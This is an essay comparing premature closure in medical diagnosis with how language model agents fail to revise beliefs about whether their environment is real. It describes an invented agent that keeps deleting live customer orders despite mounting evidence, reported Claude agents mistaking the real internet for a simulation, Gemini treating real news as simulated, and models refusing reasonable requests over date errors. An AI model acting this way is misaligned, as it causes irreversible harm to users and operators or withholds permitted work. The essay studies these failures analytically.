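# Premature closure in language model agents: how they revise beliefs about their situation

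## What premature closure means for a clinician and for an agent

Premature closure is a medical term for accepting a diagnosis too early and no longer questioning it. Writers on diagnostic error count it among the most common causes of a wrong diagnosis. Language model agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by reasoning, acting through software tools and reading the results. They also form an early view of whether a system is real or simulated, what they are allowed to do in it, and how far the task has progressed. Later results can contradict that view. Whether agents then make the same mistake as clinicians is an empirical question, and it has to be worded carefully because the meaning of "belief" is less clear for a model than for a doctor.

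Two similar cases illustrate premature closure. The clinical one is real and comes from *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013). A 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy found signs of vasculitis (inflammation of the blood vessels), and the specialists made a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis. He felt better on steroids and a second drug, and went home. Over the following months, repeated MRI scans showed the lesions growing, but nobody reconsidered the diagnosis. The clinicians had stopped recording it as provisional in his charts and no longer thought of it that way. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling with language, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

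In the agent case, which is invented, an operator tells an agent that a live online shop is a simulation for practice, and asks it to clear stale orders out of the database. The agent looks around, notes that the shop is "probably simulated, as stated", and deletes a first batch. The order page loads faster, which the agent takes as a sign that all is well. Then new orders arrive from plausible street addresses, a courier's system returns a working tracking number, and a customer writes to ask where her order has gone. Each time, the agent remarks that the simulation is very detailed. By now it has dropped the "probably" and writes "simulated shop" in its notes.

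The first conclusion was reasonable in both cases. Newman-Toker defends vasculitis as a working diagnosis because it accounted for all the recent symptoms, and the agent was relying on what its operator had told it. The clinician and the agent went wrong in how they treated the conclusion afterwards.

### Premature closure, anchoring and confirmation bias

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines premature closure as the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (Corrao and Argano, 2022) instead emphasizes stopping before all the information has been gathered or verified. The term covers both accepting a conclusion without testing it adequately and ending the search for alternatives.

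Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information, so that later information changes the judgement too little. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a clinician who mistakes an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, for a heart attack and then cannot use the conflicting findings to correct the diagnosis. Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds.

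Suppose a colleague had asked the vasculitis team, after another bad scan, how sure they were of the diagnosis. An anchored team would have lowered its estimate, but not by enough. A team with confirmation bias would have pointed to the patient's improvement and ordered a test it expected to support the diagnosis. A team that had closed would have had no new estimate to give, because it no longer treated the diagnosis as a question. The shop agent could make the same errors. If it is anchored, it goes from 99% to 98% sure after reading the customer's letter, when the letter is strong enough evidence to justify a larger drop. If it has confirmation bias, it searches the configuration files for the word "test" and never looks for live payment credentials. If it has closed, it keeps deleting and doesn't mention the matter again in its reasoning.

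Real cases tend to mix these errors. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, which put newly qualified doctors through mock emergencies, describes a sequence in which a striking early feature anchors the clinician on one hypothesis. The clinician then has to adjust away from it, but premature closure cuts the adjustment short or confirmation bias distorts it. The study also describes confirmation bias as more likely when information arrives piece by piece, as it usually does at the bedside. An agent also gets much of its evidence one tool result at a time.

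Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, argue that premature closure is a consequence of the confidence clinicians place in an early, misleading hypothesis, rather than a bias. They measured it as a drop in the time students spent reading a case, and conceded that confirmation bias could produce the same drop. In an agent, too, outward behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish premature closure from confirmation bias.

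### How an agent works

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model works. The model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a long series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers inside the layers are called activations. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

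Developers make an agent by running such a model in a loop. The model writes its reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or open a web page. Software outside the model executes the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The transcript is the full record of instructions, reasoning, actions and results. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. When the transcript gets too long for the window, some systems compact it by replacing older parts with a summary.

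A standard model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while it works, and as Herrmann and Levinstein note, it keeps no memory from one session to the next unless someone supplies it as text. An agent's information about its present circumstances is therefore all in the context window, apart from general expectations from training. A situational belief is what the agent takes to be true about those circumstances: the date, its permissions, the state of its task, whether its surroundings are real. The window holds the agent's own earlier remarks alongside the evidence. In the vasculitis case, the pathologist's uncertainty never properly reached the treating team, and the team's own uncertainty was not passed on with the patient. An agent's summary loses uncertainty in the same way when it turns "probably simulated" into "simulated".

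### What "belief" can mean for a model

One can look for a model's belief in what it states, in what its activations encode, or in what its actions presuppose.

A model's statements, including its chain of thought and its answers to direct questions, are the easiest evidence of its beliefs to collect. But a chain of thought may not faithfully reflect the computation that produced the action, as Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test of stated beliefs that needs no access to a model's internals. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate context asked the same models to make a decision about that patient. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has to go on, then also knowing its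 decision should not help anyone predict the true diagnosis. Knowing the decision did help, which showed that the models' decisions carried information their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

Activations offer a second route. Researchers train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that an internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be mostly accurate where one expects the model to know the answer, and coherent, so that rewording a claim does not change whether it is represented as true. It should also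 work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. These conditions are hard to meet. In earlier work, they tested a probe that had classified true and false statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

The condition of use matters most for agents, and Okcu and colleagues show how it can fail. They had a small open-weight model move through a text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes could tell from its activations whether it held the key with 100% accuracy, even in maze states that they had not seen in training. Yet the model still made poor moves. In three failures that the researchers give as illustrations, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and chose that direction anyway.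 They measure such mismatches with a quantity they call the belief-action gap:

gap = (expected value of the best action, given the belief) − (expected value of the action taken, given the belief)

The gap is zero when the agent takes the best action given its own belief, even if that belief is false. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning before acting cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the belief that the probes decoded became less certain. The exact sizes deserve little weight because the researchers had to infer what the model valued from its own choices, and the inferred values predicted its next move only 45% of the time after reasoning and 29% before, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

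The remaining evidence of what a model believes is how it acts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as the single number that best predicts how a model will answer and decide. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, a hidden-role game, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then inferred one number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, this number ranked the remaining responses correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time; it worked much less well for weak models. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full inference, so asking a strong model what it believes works better than sceptics might expect.

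Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the model alone or depends on its reasoning in a particular run. They had two models reason about the same case several times and questioned the model repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Two copies of one model can therefore hold different beliefs about the same facts, so a situational belief belongs to a model together with its transcript.

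All of this evidence on stated probabilities comes from one-off questions, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work. An agent's statements may be a poorer guide to what it believes when it is a thousand steps into a job. In the 2026 incidents, Claude agents mistook the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has acknowledged that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about what the models believed from their statements alone.

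### How far evidence should move a belief

To say that an agent updated too little, one needs a standard for how much it should have updated. Bayes' rule supplies it, and is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two hypotheses before an observation, and the posterior odds compare them after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An observation is disconfirming if it is less likely under the current belief than under a rival.

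The vasculitis patient's improvement on steroids had a ratio not far from 1, because steroids relieve both vasculitis and the swelling around a brain tumour. For this reason, Newman-Toker thinks the team gave the improvement too much weight. The faster order page in the invented case is similarly weak evidence, since deleting rows speeds up a real database as well as a simulated one.

Suppose the shop agent now starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the shop is a simulation, because its operator said so. It then makes ten observations, each three times as likely in a real shop as in a simulated one. If the observations are independent, their ratios multiply, and the odds favor a real shop from the fifth observation on. After all ten, the combined ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and dividing by 99 gives odds of about 596 to 1 that the shop is real.

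| What the agent observes | Combined ratio in favour of "real" | Odds, real to simulated | Probability of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Five independent observations, ratio 3 each | 243 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Ten independent observations, ratio 3 each | 59,049 | 596 to 1 | 99.8% |
| Ten observations that one faithful replica explains together | 3 | 1 to 33 | 3% |
| One observation, ratio 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

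The row with the replica assumes that a third of all simulated shops are faithful replicas, which produce exactly what a real shop would, and that the rest are crude and never produce observations of this sort. Any one observation, taken alone, is then three times as likely in a real shop as in a simulated one. The first observation rules out the crude simulations and lowers the odds that the shop is simulated from 99 to 1 down to 33 to 1. The remaining possibilities, a replica and a real shop, produce the same observations, so the likelihood ratio for each of the other nine is 1 and the probability of "real" stays at about 3%.

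An agent cannot assume this result, because it depends on how common faithful replicas were among the simulations before any observations. Suppose only one simulation in a hundred is a faithful replica, and crude ones show each telltale sign a little under a third as often as a real shop does. Each observation is still three times as likely in a real shop as in a simulation, but ten of them rule out nearly all the crude simulations and leave the real shop and the replica roughly equally likely. Ten observations with the same individual ratios can therefore justify a 3%, 50% or 99.8% probability that the shop is real. A single observation a thousand times as likely in a real shop, perhaps a message from the administrator asking why live orders are vanishing, would alone take the agent from 1% to about 91%.

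A critic can therefore judge whether an agent failed to update only by stating how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis, including how far the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Anthropic pointed out in its July 2026 report on the Claude incidents that builders of hacking exercises commonly add realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is not in itself clear evidence against a simulation. A critic who calls an agent stubborn has to say which observations would have been hard to produce in a simulation.

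The same standard applies to updating too little and updating too much. Belief inertia is when an agent's belief stays wrong after an observation that should have corrected it. Over-updating is when an agent gives up a well-supported belief because of weak evidence or a mere challenge. An agent that puts the odds at 99 to 1 against the shop being real, then declares it real after one observation with a likelihood ratio of 3, has over-updated even if the shop turns out to be real.

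### Not seeking, not weighing, not acting

An agent that does harm while mistaken about its situation may have failed to seek evidence, to weigh the evidence it had, or to act on its conclusions. The shop agent fails to seek evidence if it never messages the operator or checks whether payments reach a bank. It fails to weigh evidence if the customer's letter arrives unasked and the agent labels it scripted without considering how often simulations include such letters. It fails to act on its conclusions if it writes that the shop may well be real and then deletes the next batch. The 2026 Claude incidents include examples of each failure.

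Medicine's lists of diagnostic errors cover the first two failures well, those in seeking evidence and in weighing it. Newman-Toker names faulty data gathering, faulty information processing and faulty verification among the cognitive sources of diagnostic error. Premature closure is also a failure in seeking and weighing evidence. Failure to act is a different kind of failure, because a clinician or agent may hold a sound belief and still not act on it.

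Premature closure can also occur when an agent is right that its surroundings are probably simulated, because even a small chance that they are real can be reason enough to stop. Suppose that deleting live orders would be 50 times as harmful as needlessly halting a practice exercise. The agent should then stop once the probability that its surroundings are real exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Smolin and Wilder use the same arithmetic to set decision thresholds for their models. The agent may proceed at the initial 1%, but it should already have stopped at 3%, the figure most favourable to the replica explanation.

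These failures can look identical from outside. Yamin and colleagues note that a medical agent may skip follow-up questions because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it is trying to avoid burdening the patient, and the two causes need different remedies. Asking the agent for a probability helps to tell them apart. If the shop agent gives "real" a probability of 0.1% after the customer's letter, the fault is in how it gathered or weighed evidence. If it answers 20% and keeps deleting, more evidence is unlikely to help.

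## How clinicians settle on a wrong diagnosis

A clinician usually arrives at a wrong diagnosis in several steps. She forms a hypothesis early, and it influences which questions she asks, which tests she orders and how she reads the results, until at some point she stops looking. Researchers have studied these steps by reviewing past errors, analysing hospital records and running experiments on doctors and students. Of the three methods, the reviews cover actual harm to patients but provide the weakest evidence of what caused it.

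### Reviews of past errors

Premature closure owes much of its reputation as a cause of misdiagnosis to *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, for which Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and listed the factors that contributed to each error. They judged seven cases to be nobody's fault and counted 548 factors in the other 93, or about six per case. Organisational problems such as poor communication contributed to 65% of the cases, and faults in thinking to 74%. Clinicians most often went wrong in putting the information together, and premature closure was the most common cause. Few errors came from a lack of medical knowledge.

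With six factors per case, premature closure can rarely have been the whole explanation. The review also covers only errors, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians stop early and are right. According to PSNet, a US patient-safety site, typical estimates of the diagnostic error rate are 10% to 15%, so the large majority of diagnoses are correct. If clinicians stop considering alternatives about as often in those cases, then finding premature closure in many of the errors is weak evidence that it caused them.

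### The first hypothesis and the search for evidence

An early hypothesis can help the patient. In *Do patients' faces influence General Practitioners' cancer suspicions?*, the psychologist Olga Kostopoulou and her colleagues had family doctors think aloud as they worked through written cases, requesting information step by step. Doctors who mentioned cancer as a possibility early were more likely to refer the patient appropriately.

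Clinicians can miss a serious diagnosis because they never consider it. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family physicians a case that could have been either a heart problem or a muscular one. The physicians needed to consider the heart problem because it could have killed the patient, but 47 of them (56%) gave only the muscular diagnosis.

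Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined whether the first information doctors receive influences them in ordinary practice. They analysed 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The nurse mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of visits, although every patient had the condition.

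That small difference in wording was associated with a clear difference in testing. Ly and colleagues adjusted for the patients' known risk factors and in effect compared visits to the same doctor. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for an embolism in 8.8% of visits, compared with 13.4% of other visits, and those who did test took 15.5 minutes longer to do so. They also ordered the standard blood test for heart failure more often, in 78.0% of visits compared with 71.1%. Yet about the same share of patients in both groups turned out to have an embolism within 30 days, 1.2% and 1.1%.

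The nurses did not assign these notes at random. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure tended to have a more severe form of it and fewer risk factors for clots, so a careful doctor might reasonably have tested them somewhat less. But doctors tested them about a third less often, and embolisms were at most about a fifth rarer among them, within the margin of error of the 30-day figures. Patients who told the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably told the doctor so too, so the patient rather than the note may have swayed the doctor. Ly and colleagues could not rule this out. They also think that anchoring accounts for only a small part of all delayed diagnoses. Their evidence that it delays diagnosis at all is thin. Doctors found fewer embolisms during the visit itself when the note mentioned heart failure, but they found only about two in some 4,400 such visits.

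Ly and colleagues call the effect anchoring, but they measured a failure to seek evidence, such as not ordering a scan, rather than a misreading of results.

### Reading new findings in favour of the leading diagnosis

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, studied how physicians interpret new evidence once they favour a diagnosis. They gave 102 physicians three cases, each with two competing diagnoses. In one, a patient's fatigue could have come from diabetes or from depression. Each case opened with findings that pointed to one of the two diagnoses, followed by a series of findings chosen to favour neither. After each finding in this series, the physicians rated which diagnosis it supported and how likely the two diagnoses now seemed. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in a jumbled order, detached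 from the cases, so that they had no favoured diagnosis. The difference between the two groups' ratings measures how much favouring a diagnosis distorts the interpretation of a finding.

The physicians read neutral findings as support for the diagnosis they already leaned towards, and the more strongly they believed in it, the more they did so. Findings that should not have changed their confidence therefore increased it, and this stronger belief biased how they read the next finding. Physicians with more than ten years in practice distorted findings by an average of 1.04 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.78 for their juniors.

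In the last case, findings that opposed the first impression replaced the neutral ones. Of the physicians who had taken up the suggested diagnosis, 56% stayed committed to it. This figure is weaker evidence of bias than the ratings of neutral findings, because the two sides of the case were roughly balanced by the end. The opposing findings were the same ones that had steered other physicians towards the rival diagnosis at the start. If order had made no difference, about half of those who took a side would still have favoured the first diagnosis.

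In *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016) had 148 family physicians gather diagnostic information themselves. Each physician read a short description of a patient who might have a common, harmless condition or a rare, serious one, and picked the more likely one. The physicians then clicked on labelled buttons to reveal symptoms and test results, rated how strongly each one supported either diagnosis, and made a final choice when they felt ready. The evidence could not rule out the serious condition, so the right response was to refer the patient to a specialist. Of the physicians who settled on the harmless diagnosis, 70% did not refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious one.

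A physician's first choice strongly predicted the last, and the distorted ratings statistically accounted for all of that link. The number of items physicians uncovered did not differ between those who ended on the harmless diagnosis and those who ended on the serious one. Nurek and colleagues conclude that how doctors interpret later information may matter more than the initial hypothesis. The statistics cannot fully establish this, since a physician's ratings and final choice might both reflect a conviction that grew for some other reason. The count also doesn't show which items the physicians chose to look at. Clicking a button is quick and free, whereas a scan takes time and money, which may be why a first impression narrowed the search in the veterans' hospitals but not on the screen.

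### Stopping early

If premature closure is at work, a doctor with a tempting early hypothesis should spend less effort on the rest of the case. A rival account predicts that the doctor will take longer, because misleading information leaves two competing hypotheses to decide between. Al Essa and colleagues timed how fast students read to distinguish between these accounts.

Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each received 12 short written cases based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each case had three versions. A salient distracting finding, a striking detail that suggests the wrong disease, appeared near the beginning of one version, at the end of another, and not at all in the third. Every student saw four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens,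 and the students moved on when they were ready.

One of the patients was a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen. He drank heavily and had an enlarged, irregular liver and small spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, which are typical of liver cirrhosis, the correct diagnosis. But he had also had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier and had not recently been checked for recurrence. A student who answered "recurrent prostate cancer" had been misled by this distracting history.

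Two judges gave each answer 1 point if it was correct, half a point if it was partly correct and 0 otherwise. They also noted which wrong answers matched the distracting finding.

| Distracting finding | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors that matched the distraction | Seconds per word, whole case | Seconds per word, physical examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 | 0.486 |
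| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 | 0.410 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 | 0.466 |

The distracting finding lowered average accuracy by 59% when it came early and by 38% when it came late. In either position it more than doubled the number of errors that matched it, which a longer case alone would not explain. When the distraction came early, the students also read faster, by 11% over the whole case (about eight seconds on a case of 150 words) and by 16% on the physical examination. This goes against the competition account, which predicted slower reading.

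The evidence that faster reading caused the errors is much weaker. If premature closure caused them, an early distraction should have lowered accuracy more than a late one, because it left more of the case to skim. Accuracy was lower with the early distraction (0.11, against 0.17 with the late one), but the difference was not statistically significant, and students were misled by the distraction about equally often in both positions. The reading times are not clear-cut either. Al Essa and colleagues found a significant drop only for the early distraction, but the reading time for the late one lies exactly halfway between the other two, and they do not report a direct test of early against late.

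The instructions also encouraged the students to settle on a diagnosis quickly. The students were told to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct". These instructions were the same for every case, so they cannot by themselves explain why an early distraction sped the students up, but Al Essa and colleagues accept that they may have enlarged the effect.

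### Fixation while the situation changes

In these experiments the patient's condition did not depend on what the doctor did. An anaesthetist acts, watches how the patient responds, and acts again, which is much closer to how an agent works. Failure to revise one's view of a changing situation is called fixation, and the standard reference is De Keyser and Woods (1990). *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, lists three forms. In "this and only this" errors, the team considers a single diagnosis. In "everything but this" errors, it considers others but never the correct one. In "everything is okay" errors, it does not acknowledge that there is a problem. The invented shop agent made an "everything is okay" error when it took a faster order page as a sign that all was well.

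*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) starts from a study in which Jenny Rudolph watched 39 advanced trainees in anaesthesia deal with an emergency in a fully equipped mock operating theatre, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Each trainee took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out, and soon saw her blood oxygen falling. Asthma, a collapsed lung and too little muscle relaxant were all plausible, but the evidence contradicted each of them. The actual cause was mucus partly blocking her breathing tube, and treating her for anything else brought no lasting improvement.

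Rudolph sorted the trainees into four groups by how they went about the problem.

| Approach | Trainees | Solved the problem | Different treatment steps per diagnosis | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | Different diagnoses considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
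| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

The fixated trainees settled quickly on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept coming back to it. They had thought of nearly four diagnoses on average, but they tended to repeat the same treatment step instead of working through the steps that would have shown their preferred diagnosis to be wrong. The largest group, by contrast, thought of more diagnoses than anyone else and dropped each one before testing it. Rudolph called this "vagabonding". It resembles over-updating in an agent, and it was just as unsuccessful as fixation.

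Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model to explain how these patterns arise. The simulated doctor starts with a leading diagnosis whose plausibility is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As she carries out treatment steps, she generates cues, which support the diagnosis if it is right and count against it if it is wrong. She updates the plausibility based on these cues, but gives them less weight the more plausible the diagnosis already seems. Meanwhile, an alternative slowly becomes more plausible, and if it overtakes the leading diagnosis, she switches to it and begins a new set of treatment steps.

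Confidence in a diagnosis tends to reinforce itself because it lowers the weight of new cues. The researchers ran the model with three wrong diagnoses followed by the right one, and changed only how steeply the weight of cues falls as plausibility rises. With a steep fall, the simulated doctor never leaves her first diagnosis. With a moderate fall, she rejects the three wrong diagnoses in turn and settles on the fourth. With a shallow fall, she rejects the fourth as well, because the confirming cues arrive too slowly to keep it more plausible than the next idea. In this last case, acting faster can let her keep the right diagnosis, since it brings the confirming cues sooner.

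In the model, some resistance to new evidence is useful. The published version, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), concludes that confirmation bias helps people solve problems of this kind, though it is usually considered a defect. The researchers designed the model to reproduce the behaviour Rudolph had observed, so its success is not independent evidence that the trainees' minds worked this way. The model does show that fixation and vagabonding could come from one mechanism at different strengths.

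### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why clinicians settle on a wrong hypothesis. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, has long stressed bias. OpenAnesthesia's *Cognitive errors in anesthesiology*, a summary that includes material from a 2013 paper by Croskerry and colleagues, links most biases to fast, intuitive thinking rather than slow, analytic thinking. Clinicians are born with some of these biases and pick up others at work, and they rely more on intuition when they are tired or overloaded. Ely, Graber and Croskerry warn that familiar situations are also risky, because clinicians feel comfortable with their thoughts and may become overconfident. On this view, a doctor can know all the relevant medicine and still misdiagnose a patient.

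Geoff Norman, a researcher at McMaster University in Canada, has long argued that missing knowledge matters more. In *The stories the data can tell* (2026), a commentary on the reading-time experiment, he agrees with Al Essa and colleagues that premature closure is a convenient label for how someone reached a wrong diagnosis, not the cause of it. He also points out that they explain the errors first by closure, then by confirmation bias, then by a lack of knowledge. To support the last explanation, they cite their own earlier experiments, in which misleading information had no effect on doctors who knew the findings that tell similar diseases apart. The students in the reading-time experiment clearly knew much less, since they averaged 0.27 out of 1 even without any distraction.

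Norman's own explanation is that the student treats the distracting finding as one more piece of information about the patient. A man who has had prostate cancer is more likely than other men to have it again, so a program that applied Bayes' rule to the case would also shift towards that diagnosis. Norman reports that he confirmed this by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case. The students might therefore have reasoned soundly but reached the wrong diagnosis because the researchers had chosen cases where the obvious clue was misleading.

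His argument explains the drop in accuracy well, but not the faster reading, since a Bayesian program would give the same answer wherever the finding appeared, and Norman makes an exception for the difference between early and late. But a student who feels fairly sure and has been told to hurry has a sensible reason to read on more quickly. The experiment did not test whether students missed something on the later screens that should have changed their minds, which would be needed to show that closing was a mistake.

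The results of the 2012 experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues are harder to explain as sound reasoning. The control group provided a baseline rating for each neutral finding on its own, and physicians who already favoured a diagnosis rated the same findings differently. A Bayesian could do that only if the earlier findings changed how strongly the later one supported each diagnosis. That can happen in some cases, but it would not obviously make physicians tilt their ratings towards whichever diagnosis they had happened to read about first.

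Studies differ on how much a lack of knowledge contributes to diagnostic errors. Graber, Franklin and Gordon rarely found it. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of closed malpractice claims, found failures of knowledge in 48% of 181 errors and failures of judgement in 79%. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (2022), Watari, Tokuda and colleagues asked 130 physicians about the diagnostic error they remembered best. Residents, in their first two years after graduation, blamed a lack of knowledge and experience more than bias.

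The disagreement may be partly about what counts as knowledge. A doctor can know two diseases well and still not know the one finding that distinguishes them. A reviewer would probably see no gap in her knowledge and attribute the error to premature closure, whereas Norman would say that she stopped early because nothing she knew gave her a reason to continue. If he is right, the same behaviour can come from biased thinking or from a missing fact, and the case record often will not show which.

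### Seeing bias once the outcome is known

The reviewers in these studies generally knew that the diagnosis had been wrong. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested how much that knowledge affects the biases reviewers find. Thirty-seven physicians read eight ambiguous cases and chose from a list the biases they saw in the doctor's reasoning. The ending implied that the diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

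The reviewers also disagreed about which biases were present, even though Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. Their agreement on individual biases was between 0.000 and 0.044, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This weakens any ranking of biases that depends on reviewers who know how the case ended, including the one that made premature closure the leading cause of error. The malpractice study has the same weakness, because its reviewers knew how the lawsuits had turned out. In the Japanese survey, physicians judged their own mistakes using a list of ten biases with definitions. They named about three per error, most often anchoring (60.0%) and premature closure (58.5%). Someone who reads an agent's transcript after the agent has done harm is in much the same position as these reviewers. The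 hospital records and the experiments on distortion and reading time avoid the problem because they compare groups, so nobody has to identify a bias in an individual case.

Training can make reviewers more consistent, but reviewers who have practised together can agree and still apply a label too freely. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, two specialists studied the definitions, practised on ten sessions and discussed their differences, then rated 70 simulated emergencies handled by newly qualified doctors. They agreed well on every error except overconfidence. The doctors they judged to have anchored took longer to reach a diagnosis, so the ratings captured something real. But the specialists saw premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions, although the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 85%. The doctor must therefore have been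 right in most of the sessions where the specialists saw premature closure, at least 42 in all.

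## How agents commit to a first reading of their situation

An agent's first view of its situation comes from its instructions, from expectations it learned in training, and from the first results it reads. In the invented shop, the operator's instructions included the word "simulation", and the agent found nothing in a quick look around the database to suggest otherwise. Researchers have tested all three sources, though mostly with factual questions rather than beliefs about an agent's own situation.

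### Expectations learned in training

People use a model for months or years after its training data end. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured which year models implicitly treat as current. They gave each model sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether it gave a higher probability to a past-tense verb ("was") or to a present or future one ("is", "will"). They took the current year to be the first one for which the past tense was no longer more likely. Across 13 models, that year differed from the end of the training data by only about ten months on average.

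The researchers then tried to change this year by stating another one in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. When asked for the current year, the models gave the new one in 94.6% of their answers, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore repeat the year it has just read while other parts of its processing still reflect an older one. Choosing a verb is very different from choosing an action, however, so the experiment does not show that the older year would affect an agent's decisions.

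Google's Gemini 3 Pro disbelieved the date it was given. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post from November 2025, describes a newsletter writer asking the model to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning the model placed that date in the future and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, reports the same behaviour with web search switched on. When asked about a recent event involving the vice president, the model found real news stories but judged them "almost certainly simulated". It took the date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it.

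These are individual users' accounts, and Google shows only a summary of the model's reasoning. But the two posts agree closely, and van Adrichem and colleagues cite other reports of models refusing reasonable requests because of similar mistakes about dates.

Gemini's reasoning has the same structure as the replica explanation in the shop case, since a faithful simulation of 2026 would contain the same news stories as the real 2026. Its mistake was in the odds it started with. Models are always used after their training data ends, so a model should expect the current date to be later than that data. A commenter on the February post suggested teaching models this in training. Gemini nearly always gave a reasonable answer anyway, because it played along with what it took to be a scenario, but an agent that deleted records while playing along would do real damage.

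Models also have outdated expectations about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt to tell them. The models named the right family but not the right version. They barely changed their estimates when given web access and the chance to test their own abilities. Variengien acknowledges that these are quick experiments. Training in simulated environments could likewise lead an agent to expect that its next environment is simulated.

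### What the instructions supply

Instructions can change an agent's answers even when they are irrelevant to the question. The software that formats a model's input often inserts today's date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, varied only this date while six models took four standard tests, in which the date should not matter. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Overall scores moved by only about two percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out.

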